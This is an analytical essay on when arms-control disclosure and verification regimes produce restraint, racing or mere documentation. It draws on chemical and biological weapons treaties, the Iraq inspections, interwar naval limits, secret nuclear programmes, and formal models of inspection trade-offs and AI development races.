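# When Disclosure Regimes Prevent Dangerous Technologies and When They Only Document Them

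## What disclosure regimes and bans are, and how to tell whether they worked

A disclosure regime is a standing arrangement under which states or companies report to others what they possess or are doing. Governments have set up such regimes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for sales of equipment with military uses, and more recently for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Some regimes also ban or limit the activity, while others involve only reporting. People disagree about what reporting achieves by itself. A state that must reveal a dangerous programme may give it up, or it may continue the programme while others simply know more about it.

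The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention are useful to compare because they ban similar kinds of weapon and differ mainly in what happens after a state joins. The biological treaty came into force in 1975, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it in *Biological Weapons Convention* as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The chemical treaty followed in 1997. Nearly every state belongs to both. The peace research institute SIPRI counts 190 parties to the biological treaty, and the chemical one has 193. A state that joins the chemical treaty must give the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a detailed account of its weapons and factories within 30 days, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check it. The biological treaty has no inspectors, though its members exchange reports. In *A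 tale of two anniversaries*, Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) puts the lack of a verification system first among the things that need fixing.

Inspections don't fully explain whether a ban works. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies, gives some evidence that they matter. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a ban that had no inspectors, and defectors exposed the programme after the treaty had failed to. But the case studies also record that Syria used chemical weapons even though that ban has inspectors. And as far as anyone can tell, most countries have kept the biological weapons ban.

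### Declarations, checks and limits

A declaration is a party's own formal statement of what it holds or does. For chemical weapons, the OPCW rules require the total quantity of each chemical, the name and geographical coordinates of every storage site, a diagram of where the bunkers are, and an inventory that includes even unfilled munitions. The OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* also requires information about the past, such as whether the state has transferred or received any chemical weapons since 1 January 1946. All of this information comes from the party with the most reason to distort it.

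Verification means checking that claim, or checking compliance with a limit, by means the declaring party does not control. The familiar form is on-site inspection. A state with chemical weapons must give inspectors access to them immediately after declaring them, and may then move the weapons only to a destruction plant. States also monitor one another from outside with satellites and seismometers, which do not require the other state's consent. Diplomats call these national technical means. The two kinds of checking can work together. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, required each side to open its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could see inside.

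No system of this kind catches every violation. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification group VERTIC, sets a more modest standard: a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

Limits are mainly either bans, which permit none of something, or caps, which permit it up to a set number, as the START treaties did. (The last of those treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, according to Global Security Review.) Bans are easier to check, because finding a single forbidden missile proves a violation, whereas checking a cap requires a count. UNIDIR reports that this encouraged American and Soviet negotiators in 1987 to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles altogether instead of leaving each side a few.

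Zero is harder to define when a thing is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and military applications, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Most toxic chemicals are dual-use. Committees of the League of Nations faced this problem before the disarmament conference of 1932. According to Zanders, they rejected a list of forbidden substances because new discoveries would make it outdated, and they also rejected tests based on toxicity or chemical structure. They chose instead to define the weapons by their intended purpose. Both modern treaties inherited that solution, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. A government may therefore keep tear gas for its police but may not use it as a method of warfare. Because the substance is the same in both cases, a laboratory sample can't settle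 whether it is a weapon, and the owner's declarations of quantities and uses become part of the evidence.

### Where five regimes sit

Two questions separate the main regimes. Does the regime limit the activity? And does anyone check what the parties report?

| | Outsiders check | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits the activity** | Chemical Weapons Convention: bans the weapons, and inspectors test each declaration. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: bars states without nuclear weapons from making them, and inspectors check their nuclear material. | Biological Weapons Convention: bans the weapons, and members exchange reports that no inspectorate examines. |
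| **Sets no limit** | Open Skies Treaty: leaves armed forces alone, but members must let others fly over and photograph them. | Wassenaar Arrangement: leaves each arms or technology sale to the seller, and members tell one another about sales and refusals. |

The entries are simplified. Members of Open Skies file little paperwork about their forces because the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) lets them observe each other's forces directly, requiring each member to accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights. (The United States and Russia have both left; SIPRI reports that the other 32 parties pledged to continue.) The Wassenaar countries do promise to control exports of everything on a shared list, but the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) leaves the decision on each sale to the exporting state, and one member's refusal does not oblige the rest to refuse.

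The top right and bottom left of the table also show two strategies. A transparency-first strategy requires reporting and sets few or no limits on the activity itself. A prohibition-first strategy bans or caps the activity, with or without reports to back the ban. Pure versions are rare. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, comes close to pure prohibition. It required no declarations and, as Zanders points out, it let states keep their arsenals. Open Skies comes close to pure transparency.

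Regimes also move along the range. The biological treaty ran for eleven years before its members agreed, in 1986, to exchange reports. A state can also submit to checks without a treaty, which Patton and Podvig (2025) call demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty*. As *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) summarizes it, the state publishes a detailed protocol for proving that it is keeping a promise, relies on open data instead of intelligence estimates, and may invite independent observers.

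### How a report could change conduct

Disclosure can work only by influencing someone's decision, and it might do so in four ways.

Reassurance is the benefit of disclosure that diplomats mention most. Fear of what a rival may be building gives a state a reason to build, and a report showing that the rival is not building weakens that fear. The members of the biological treaty started their exchange to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", a phrase quoted in UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention*. But a report calms a rival only if a state with something to hide would have found it harder to file the same report. UNIDIR warns that a cheating state may use a verification system to claim that it is complying. Checks are useful even when nobody is cheating, because they give rivals a reason to believe honest reports.

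Exposure can instead deter the violator. A state that expects inspectors, satellites or a neighbour's analysts to check its declaration against the facts may decide that a secret programme is too risky. The checks need not be perfect, since a violator can never be certain that nobody has noticed. But detection does not guarantee punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material, can report a violation to the UN Security Council but, as Wasil and colleagues stress, cannot act on it. Exposure alone is unlikely to deter a government that does not mind getting caught or that trusts an ally on the Council to protect it.

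Reports also reach people outside the bargain, who can press the discloser to change or prepare for the worst. Landmine Monitor, a consortium of campaign groups, publishes an annual account of how states treat the ban on landmines, including states that never joined. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) explains that any member of Open Skies could buy copies of the pictures from any other member's flight, so a government without spy satellites could hold its own evidence. To discourage undercutting, Wassenaar requires a member that licenses a sale which another member refused within the past three years to tell all the others within 60 days. Preparation is less visible than pressure. A neighbour that learns of a weapon can buy gas masks, seek allies or stockpile medicines, whether or not the weapon's owner changes anything.

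Finally, disclosure can work inside the disclosing government, because officials have to find out what it has before they can fill in a declaration. The chemical treaty also covers weapons that a state discovers after its first declaration, which it must report, secure and destroy. In January 1976 the heads of all US federal departments and agencies certified to the President that they complied with the biological treaty, which they could hardly have done without asking their own laboratories. A signed certificate does not prove that anyone changed course, but it gives a particular official a reason to check, and something to lose if the certificate turns out to be false.

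### How it could backfire

Whether a report alarms its readers depends a good deal on what they believed beforehand. If a government truthfully declares 500 warheads, a rival that had feared 1,000 can relax, but one that had assumed 200 may start building more. The government may not know what its rival had assumed.

Reports can also help anyone who wants to copy a dangerous process, and a chemical weapons declaration, with its coordinates and bunker plans, could serve as a target list. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past arms control by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives this as one reason such agreements are rare, because transparency that would reassure a competitor might also show it where a state's own forces are vulnerable. This is called the transparency-security trade-off. When the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty in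 2020, it accused Russia of having "weaponized" the treaty's flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, as The Moscow Times reported in *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). That accusation came from a government explaining its own exit. The treaty's designers had foreseen the danger, and they limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres and radar to three metres, allowed only sensors that every member could buy, and barred observers from collecting electronic signals.

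Other regimes protect secrets differently. Under managed access, the inspected party may cover equipment and switch off computers. The Wassenaar countries keep everything they exchange confidential. This secrecy also has a drawback, because campaigners and small neighbours cannot put pressure on a seller over a sale they never hear about.

### Three outcomes

Here, "restraint" means that the activity stopped, shrank or never began, and that disclosure contributed. "Racing" means that others sped up or expanded their activity because of what somebody disclosed. "Documentation only" means that the record grew and the activity went on as before.

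The condition about disclosure makes this test stricter than the usual one. CNAS counts arms control as successful when states hold back in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon, and treats success as a matter of degree, since even the best agreements have violators. That definition is sensible for judging a whole treaty, but it includes restraint that reporting did not cause. A state may scrap a weapon because it is useless, because it is too expensive, or because the ban itself made it disreputable. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing what the activity looked like before and after, what new information somebody learned from the disclosure, and whether a person with the power to decide acted on it.

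Whether a regime worked can differ between parties to the same treaty, or for one party in different decades. A report may save lives even when the outcome is documentation only, for example if a neighbouring country reads it and stockpiles antidotes while the weapons programme continues.

### Two traps in judging causes

Comparing a disclosure treaty's members with non-members can make the treaty look more effective than it is, because parties that mean to comply disclose more readily. UNIDIR observes that an effective verification system may deter the few states that do not intend to honour the treaty from joining. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a certain weapon, and that five of them join a disclosure treaty along with all 80 of the others. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect and every state that wants the weapon builds it. Five of the 85 members, or about 6 per cent, would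 then build the weapon, compared with all 15 non-members.

The choice of weapon can also affect whether a regime succeeds. CNAS finds that many successful agreements cover weapons of modest military value. It contrasts chemical weapons, which most states gave up, with nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but which their owners kept. A regime that works for a weapon few armies wanted may do nothing about one they do want.

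Simply counting violations also misses the ones a regime prevented. A programme that a government considered and dropped for fear of discovery leaves no factory for inspectors to find, and often no public record. UNIDIR similarly notes that finance ministries can see what verification costs, but that the benefit of preventing a war or an arms race is much harder to put a figure on.

Silence is also hard to interpret because states that hide their programmes well are silent too. Zanders takes the fact that no state will admit to an offensive biological weapons programme as evidence that the norm is strong. It may well be, but the Soviet Union had such a programme and did not admit to it either. In such cases it helps to have evidence of how the decision was made, such as minutes in which officials weigh the risk of getting caught, an archive that opens after a government falls, or a half-built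 plant that somebody ordered closed the month before an inspection. Such evidence is scarce, and it is most informative where a state wanted the weapon and could have built it.

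## Models of when inspection makes restraint possible

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) uses a mathematical model to work out when inspections could lead a state that wants a weapon and could build it to hold back. The paper starts from the puzzle that states arm largely without agreed limits, even though two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing on whatever settlement an arms race would have led to. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

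Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why states fail to agree on arms control, explains less than it seems to. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it, so we still need to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

### The bargain

Two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. One, the builder, may arm, and the other, the watcher, wants to know whether it does.

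The watcher moves first in each period. It can take a costly action that ends the game, which stands for anything from an invasion to sanctions to an arms build-up of its own, or it can offer a division of what is in dispute for that period. The builder then decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. Rejecting the offer also leads to conflict. If the builder accepts, it chooses in secret whether to spend an amount k on a weapons programme, which succeeds in that period with probability λ and can be tried again in the next period if it fails. A success becomes public at once, since the builder wants to bargain with its new weapon. If the builder has been working on a weapon without success, the watcher finds out with probability τ, and it never gets a false alarm.

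Without a deal, the builder arms, because an armed state gets better offers, and the watcher either tolerates this or fights. Under a deal, the builder refrains and the watcher offers it more than it otherwise would. If the watcher catches the builder cheating, the extra offers stop and both return to how they behave without a deal. The surplus, S, is what the two sides together save by avoiding the arming or the war. The watcher can give up to all of S, but beyond that it would do better without the deal.

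Coe and Vaynman show that a deal with no inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here W is the value of the future to the builder once it has the weapon, V is the value of the future to the builder if the watcher catches it, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, discounted because the gain arrives next period, minus the cost of the programme. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose, which equals the surplus times the probability that the cheating comes to light, either because the programme works (λ) or because it fails and the watcher detects it anyway (τ(1 − λ)).

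Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9 and the disputed good is worth 1 per period, so owning all of it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The programme costs 0.1 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of success each time, and a builder that gets caught has a future worth 4. If the watcher would tolerate the arming without a deal, the surplus is the builder's expected discounted cost of arming. The builder pays 0.1 each period until it succeeds, with a 90 per cent chance of having to continue each time, and it values next period's payment at 90 per cent of this period's. The total is therefore 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.526.

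If the weapon would raise the value of the builder's future to 8, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.09 × 4 = 0.26, and the left side reaches 0.26 only when τ is about 0.5, meaning the watcher has an even chance of detecting the programme in each period. If the weapon would raise that value only to 6, the temptation falls to 0.08, and a detection chance of about 8 per cent per period is enough. Under this weaker monitoring, a builder that cheated persistently would finish its weapon undetected about 59 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent under the stricter monitoring, but cheating still isn't worthwhile because the gain is small.

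The monitoring a deal needs depends on how much difference a secret weapon would make. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one secret bomb matters far more in a world that has none. A ban may still be easier to verify than a cap, but detecting a violation of it is more urgent.

### When inspections help the attacker

If national technical means and spies can't provide the necessary level of detection, the builder can raise τ by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether the builder was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Even if arming would give the builder nearly all of the 10 in the example, a detection probability of about 88 per cent would deter it.

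But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also see the base's defences. They may include spies. The watcher therefore gains an advantage in any later fight, which is the transparency-security trade-off at work. A deal with inspections has to meet a version of the condition above and also a second one:

1 + δW′ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W′ is what the watcher would get by attacking after its inspectors have learned some of the builder's secrets. The left side adds what the watcher could get by attacking to what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. The right side is the total to be shared, which is 10 in the example. If the left side is larger, no division will keep both states in the deal. With W at 8, the deal can hold only if W′ is at most about 5.71.

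Suppose that attacking a builder that allows no inspections is worth 5 to the watcher. If inspections raise detection to 50 per cent and the value of an attack to 5.2, the deal holds. But suppose harmless visits can raise detection only to 30 per cent, and going further means entering the bases where the builder keeps the rest of its army, which makes an attack worth 6. The builder will then cheat if detection is 30 per cent or lower, and the watcher will attack if it is higher. No level of openness works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

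In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state arming without a deal in their model stays closed even though its rival already knows that it is arming. It does so only to protect itself in case of war. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore be hiding a weapon, or it may be hiding other information that would help its rival in a war. They also analyze a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other, and there a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

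The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the activity and the state being inspected. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large and few, and they work slowly. Turning that material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases, so inspectors checking a ban on it would need access to far more sites. Inspectors learn little new in a country with a free press and privately owned factories, but a great deal in one where the army owns the factories and the government hides the condition of both.

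### Iraq, 1991–2003

Coe and Vaynman's main example of a deal that the trade-off prevented is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and made lifting severe sanctions conditional on its cooperation with inspectors. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. In 2003 the United States invaded to end Iraq's weapons programmes, which no longer existed.

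Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspections in the years between. UNSCOM recorded Iraq's promise of "immediate and unimpeded access" in July 1991, but two months later Iraq blocked the first inspection team that planned to use helicopters. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the Security Council demanded unrestricted access again on 12 June 1996, and Iraq turned away another team the next day. UNSCOM also noted that Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave in November 1997.

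Coe and Vaynman argue that neither kind of deal could have worked. Outside monitoring was too weak, since American intelligence had not realised before the war how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon. Inspections strong enough to reassure Washington would have endangered Saddam Hussein personally, because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The security service that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who interviewed its staff about weapons would also learn how he was protected. He lived in palaces big enough to hide a laboratory. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would threaten the regime's security. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the blocked visits were to palaces or to the security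 service's sites.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on the same captured records, argues instead that Iraq expected punishment whatever it revealed. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993 in the hope that sanctions would end, but they did not. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had helped direct the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to the inspectors. Iraq expected him to reveal everything, so it moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm to blame him, then handed them over. The CIA concluded years later that Iraq was sincerely trying to disclose what it had hidden, but at the time the documents persuaded outsiders that it was very good at lying.

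Both readings fit the late 1990s, and fear of intrusive inspections did matter by then, according to the chapter, especially after 1998. The expectation of punishment better explains the early years, when Iraq went to great lengths to hide programmes that were already over. At Rashdiya, officials stripped a centrifuge laboratory to its frame and dug away the topsoil so that inspectors wouldn't find traces of enriched uranium. The expectation of punishment also helps explain 1998. Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* describes how the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special procedures that February for inspecting eight presidential sites. If the danger to Saddam had been the only obstacle, procedures designed to reduce it might have lasted. But Iraq stopped cooperating in August, and by then American officials had said openly that disarming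 would not be enough to end the sanctions.

By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the case also departs from the model in two ways. In the model, everyone knows how much the builder has to fear from inspections, but American officials largely did not know and took Iraq's refusals as proof of guilt. The model also rules out false alarms, whereas American intelligence wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that frequent false alarms make deals harder to sustain, since an honest state may be punished anyway. This seems to have been a large part of the problem for the Iraqis.

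### Battleships, armies and aircraft

Between the world wars the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 set maximum sizes, total tonnages and gun calibres, and neither provided for inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. A French delegate remarked that it was rather difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Navies could exceed the tonnage rules slightly without anyone noticing, but the British Admiralty expected to hear of any large excess. In the model's terms, τ was high enough without inspections.

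Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. A country with conscription could turn civilians into troops quickly, and a factory that made passenger planes could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany, where their inspectors closely supervised disarmament. Britain refused to accept such inspections itself. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know it. The United States worried about what Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines.

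British cabinet papers show a kind of harm that the model does not quite capture. Ministers worried about an attack, but also about France, which relied on Britain's promise under the Treaty of Locarno to defend it against Germany. Inspections would have revealed that Britain had little means of keeping that promise. The model includes only a watcher and a builder, so it leaves out what an ally might conclude.

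The naval treaties held for over a decade, during which the powers spent less on large warships. Other arming continued, and Germany and Japan eventually abandoned the limits. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether negotiators were simply trying to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little sign of this in the conference transcripts and the British and American internal papers they read, and each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. They then applied the model to the superpowers' nuclear talks, where satellites provided the monitoring that spies and newspapers had provided for battleships.

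### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two properties of a technology that determine how severe the trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. A deal needs more monitoring when military and civilian use look alike, and monitoring reveals more when the technology is widespread, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing sees many others. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), which applies their work to limits on the computing power used for AI, gives the example of a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets.

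A warship's armour and heavy guns set it apart from a freighter, but distinguishability also depends on whether military and civilian versions are made on different production lines, whether armies and civilians deploy them differently, and how long a conversion would take. Integration depends on how many jobs the technology does and how easily it can be used for another.

Nuclear technology shows why it helps to consider the two properties separately. The same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for a bomb, so nobody can tell from a distance which it is doing. But nuclear plants are few and separate from most other industry and most military work, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or shipyards. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that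 they had no bomb, since Moscow would then have less reason to attack. Warships, by contrast, are easy to identify but hard to inspect without revealing other information. Both navies and merchants use ships widely, and a shipyard tour would give away a great deal, but it isn't necessary because anyone can recognise a battleship from outside.

Agreements mostly fail when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections could have settled some of the doubts about what a spacecraft was for, but American officials thought letting Soviet inspectors near American satellites would reveal too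 much.

Judgements about how to classify a technology can differ. Vaynman and Volpe class military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart, but the interwar officials whom Coe and Vaynman quote complained of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Aircraft have changed a good deal since then, which may account for the difference.

### What the models leave out

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that detection always brings punishment, which is its weakest point for judging real treaties. In Iraq, detection often went unpunished. Saiontz's *A Chronology of Diminishing Response* describes how the Security Council's reactions softened during the 1990s. The Council rebuked Iraq harshly at first, but after 1993 it stopped declaring Iraq in "material breach" for obstructing inspectors.

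If the watcher in the worked example acts on only half of the violations it detects, the chance of punishment is half the chance of detection. Deterring the builder that would gain 4 from its weapon then requires an almost 100 per cent chance of detection per period, instead of 50. If the watcher acts less often than that, no amount of inspection will deter this builder. Deterring the builder that would gain only 2 still requires just 15 per cent. Weak enforcement can therefore ruin a deal when the builder has a lot to gain, though it does little harm when the gain is small.

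Coe and Vaynman offer a partial answer: the punishment in their model doesn't require a court or a vote. The watcher goes back to what it would have done without a deal, which it wants to do anyway. This is convincing for two rivals but less so for the Security Council, where France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in return for partial compliance while the United States and Britain held out for complete disarmament. Several watchers with different aims can fail to punish a violation or to reward compliance.

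Timing also matters, because discovery is useful only while the watcher can still respond. Daley points out that a regime that finds a forbidden AI training run after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". The model partly allows for this by giving W to a builder that succeeds before anyone notices, but it assumes that the builder then announces its success. A state that wanted a weapon to use in a war, rather than to bargain with, might say nothing.

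Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases. They say they chose them to differ in period, weapon and type of state, and that the arms races in them account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But a theory can fit several important cases that its authors know well and still do poorly on the rest. Vaynman and Volpe partly address this problem by trying to cover every modern weapon technology, 24 in all, instead of a sample. Of the five they class as both hard to distinguish and widely used, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Five is a small number, though, and the researchers who proposed the theory also did the classifying.

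Rivals may not usually get as far as arguing about inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks today's great powers mostly do not. Their leaders haven't had a scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that looks eager for a deal invites its rival to demand something in return, such as concessions over Ukraine. The model leaves out this posturing because it assumes each side already knows what the other wants. It predicts a deal whenever there is no trade-off, which is hard to believe of governments that won't open talks.

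Coe and Vaynman respond to arguments from domestic politics that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off keeps inspections weak. If inspections were harmless, negotiators could agree to as many as the hawks wanted. That may be right about senators who doubt the verification, but it does not explain leaders who see no urgency. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible. In her account, rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while those that expected deception accept intensive verification as a calculated risk.

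## Models of how exposure can spread violations or speed up a race

In Coe and Vaynman's model, only one rival is watching, and it punishes any violation it sees. In practice, other states may also hear about the violation, and most people assume that this helps. Louis Brandeis popularised the idea that sunlight is the best disinfectant, and many scholars of international institutions hold some version of it, since publicity can pressure the violator and reassure everyone else.

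The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity can also spread violations, through pessimism and through threat. Pessimism matters because a government may obey a rule partly because it believes that nearly everyone else does and that cheating would disgrace it. If it learns that several others have cheated, it expects less disgrace. Similarly, researchers have found that taxpayers can become more willing to evade tax when they learn how many others do. Threat matters because a government that learns a neighboring enemy has a forbidden weapon may decide that it needs one too. A distant country's weapon poses no such threat, but it can still cause pessimism.

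### When an enforcer keeps quiet

Carnegie and Carson's model has three states: a possible violator, an enforcer with better intelligence than anyone else, and a bystander. The violator decides whether to break the rule. The enforcer sees that decision and knows how much the violator gains from breaking the rule and how severely it can punish the violator. The enforcer then either publishes its evidence or hides it. Hiding it leaves the enforcer slightly worse off, since the concealment may come to light later. If the enforcer publishes, the violator can give up and escape punishment, or carry on and be punished. The bystander, which knows only what the enforcer has revealed, then decides whether to break the rule as well. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply.

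If publicity would make the violator back down, the enforcer publishes, and the bystander sees that the rule still holds. If the violator won't back down but the bystander would obey anyway, the enforcer also publishes, because hiding the violation has a downside and no benefit. The enforcer hides a violation only when it can't reverse it and the news would provoke the bystander to break the rule too.

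Hiding violations works only if the bystander finds silence reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 states in the violator's position don't want to cheat. The enforcer can publicly force ten of the other 20 to back down, and it hides the remaining ten. A bystander that has heard nothing is dealing with one of 90 states, ten of which are cheating, so the chance of a hidden violation is about 11 per cent. It will hold back as long as being unarmed beside an armed neighbour is less than eight times as bad as arming for no reason. If the enforcer couldn't reverse any violations, it would hide all 20. The chance would then be 20 per cent, and the bystander would hold back only if being caught unarmed were less than four times as bad as arming for no reason.

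Carnegie and Carson accept that hiding violations can backfire, because states that suspect the enforcer of covering for violators may arm against weapons that don't exist. The enforcer can't fix this by promising to publish every violation it finds, because it will want to break that promise as soon as it finds one it can't reverse.

### American secrets about other countries' bombs

Carnegie and Carson tested the enforcer's part of the theory using declassified documents on how the United States handled what it knew about 13 secret nuclear programmes from 1968 onwards, counting Iraq before and after 1990 as two. The theory predicted that Washington would hide five of them (Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq), and they found that it did. It publicised the other eight.

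By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that no pressure would make it give the weapon up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build their own bombs, which is the threat mechanism. They also worried that countries Israel did not threaten, such as India, Japan and Sweden, might conclude that the new norm against nuclear weapons was weak. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, visited in September 1969, the two governments agreed to keep the arsenal secret. Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and Nixon probably promised in return not to press it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

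In South Korea in 1975 the danger of imitation was also high, but the United States had a lot of leverage, including $225 million a year in military aid. It leaked news of the programme to newspapers, consulted possible suppliers and threatened to cut its support. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium for a bomb, and that December it suspended the weapons programme. American officials doubted that they could stop Brazil's programme, but they did not expect Argentina to build a bomb in response, so they made no secret of it. The pressure angered Brazil and Argentina so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear matters.

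An alternative explanation, that Washington protected its friends, fits only some of the cases. Washington hid the nuclear programmes of Iraq and India, which were not allies, and exposed that of South Korea, which was. The explanation fits Pakistan better, as Carnegie and Carson admit. American law required sanctions on countries that pursued the bomb, so acknowledging an ally's programme could have meant sanctioning that ally. Carnegie and Carson's coding is also generous, since it counts a private warning to another government as publicity.

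The larger limitation is that the documents show what American officials feared, and they may have been wrong. In all five cases where officials expected exposure to set off further violations, they hid what they knew, so there is no case of deliberate exposure to test that fear. The New York Times reported on the Israeli arsenal in 1970, but neither the United States nor Israel confirmed it, which left other states room for doubt.

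### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Where no rule limits an activity, there are no violations to expose, but competitors can still learn how far along their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI and finds that the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

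Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it sets its safety level s at half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak one has to take more risk to have a chance of winning. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets s equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety than that, the other team could overtake it by dropping almost all of its own precautions, and would do so because losing is worth nothing to it.

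| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Publicity therefore makes unequal races safer and close races much more dangerous. It raises the risk on average, because under secrecy the risk is high only when both teams are weak, whereas under publicity it is high whenever they are close, which happens more often. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose full safety in this example and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI was close to this situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

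When enmity is low, secrecy can be riskier than publicity. If e and µ are both 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78 per cent under secrecy and 67 per cent under publicity. In the two-team example, making capabilities private lowers the average risk by about 8 percentage points, while halving enmity and keeping capabilities public lowers it by about 19. So exchanging information could be worthwhile if it made the teams trust each other more, even though it revealed their positions.

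The model also leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this by giving a state with a given lead in score a chance of winning equal to

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

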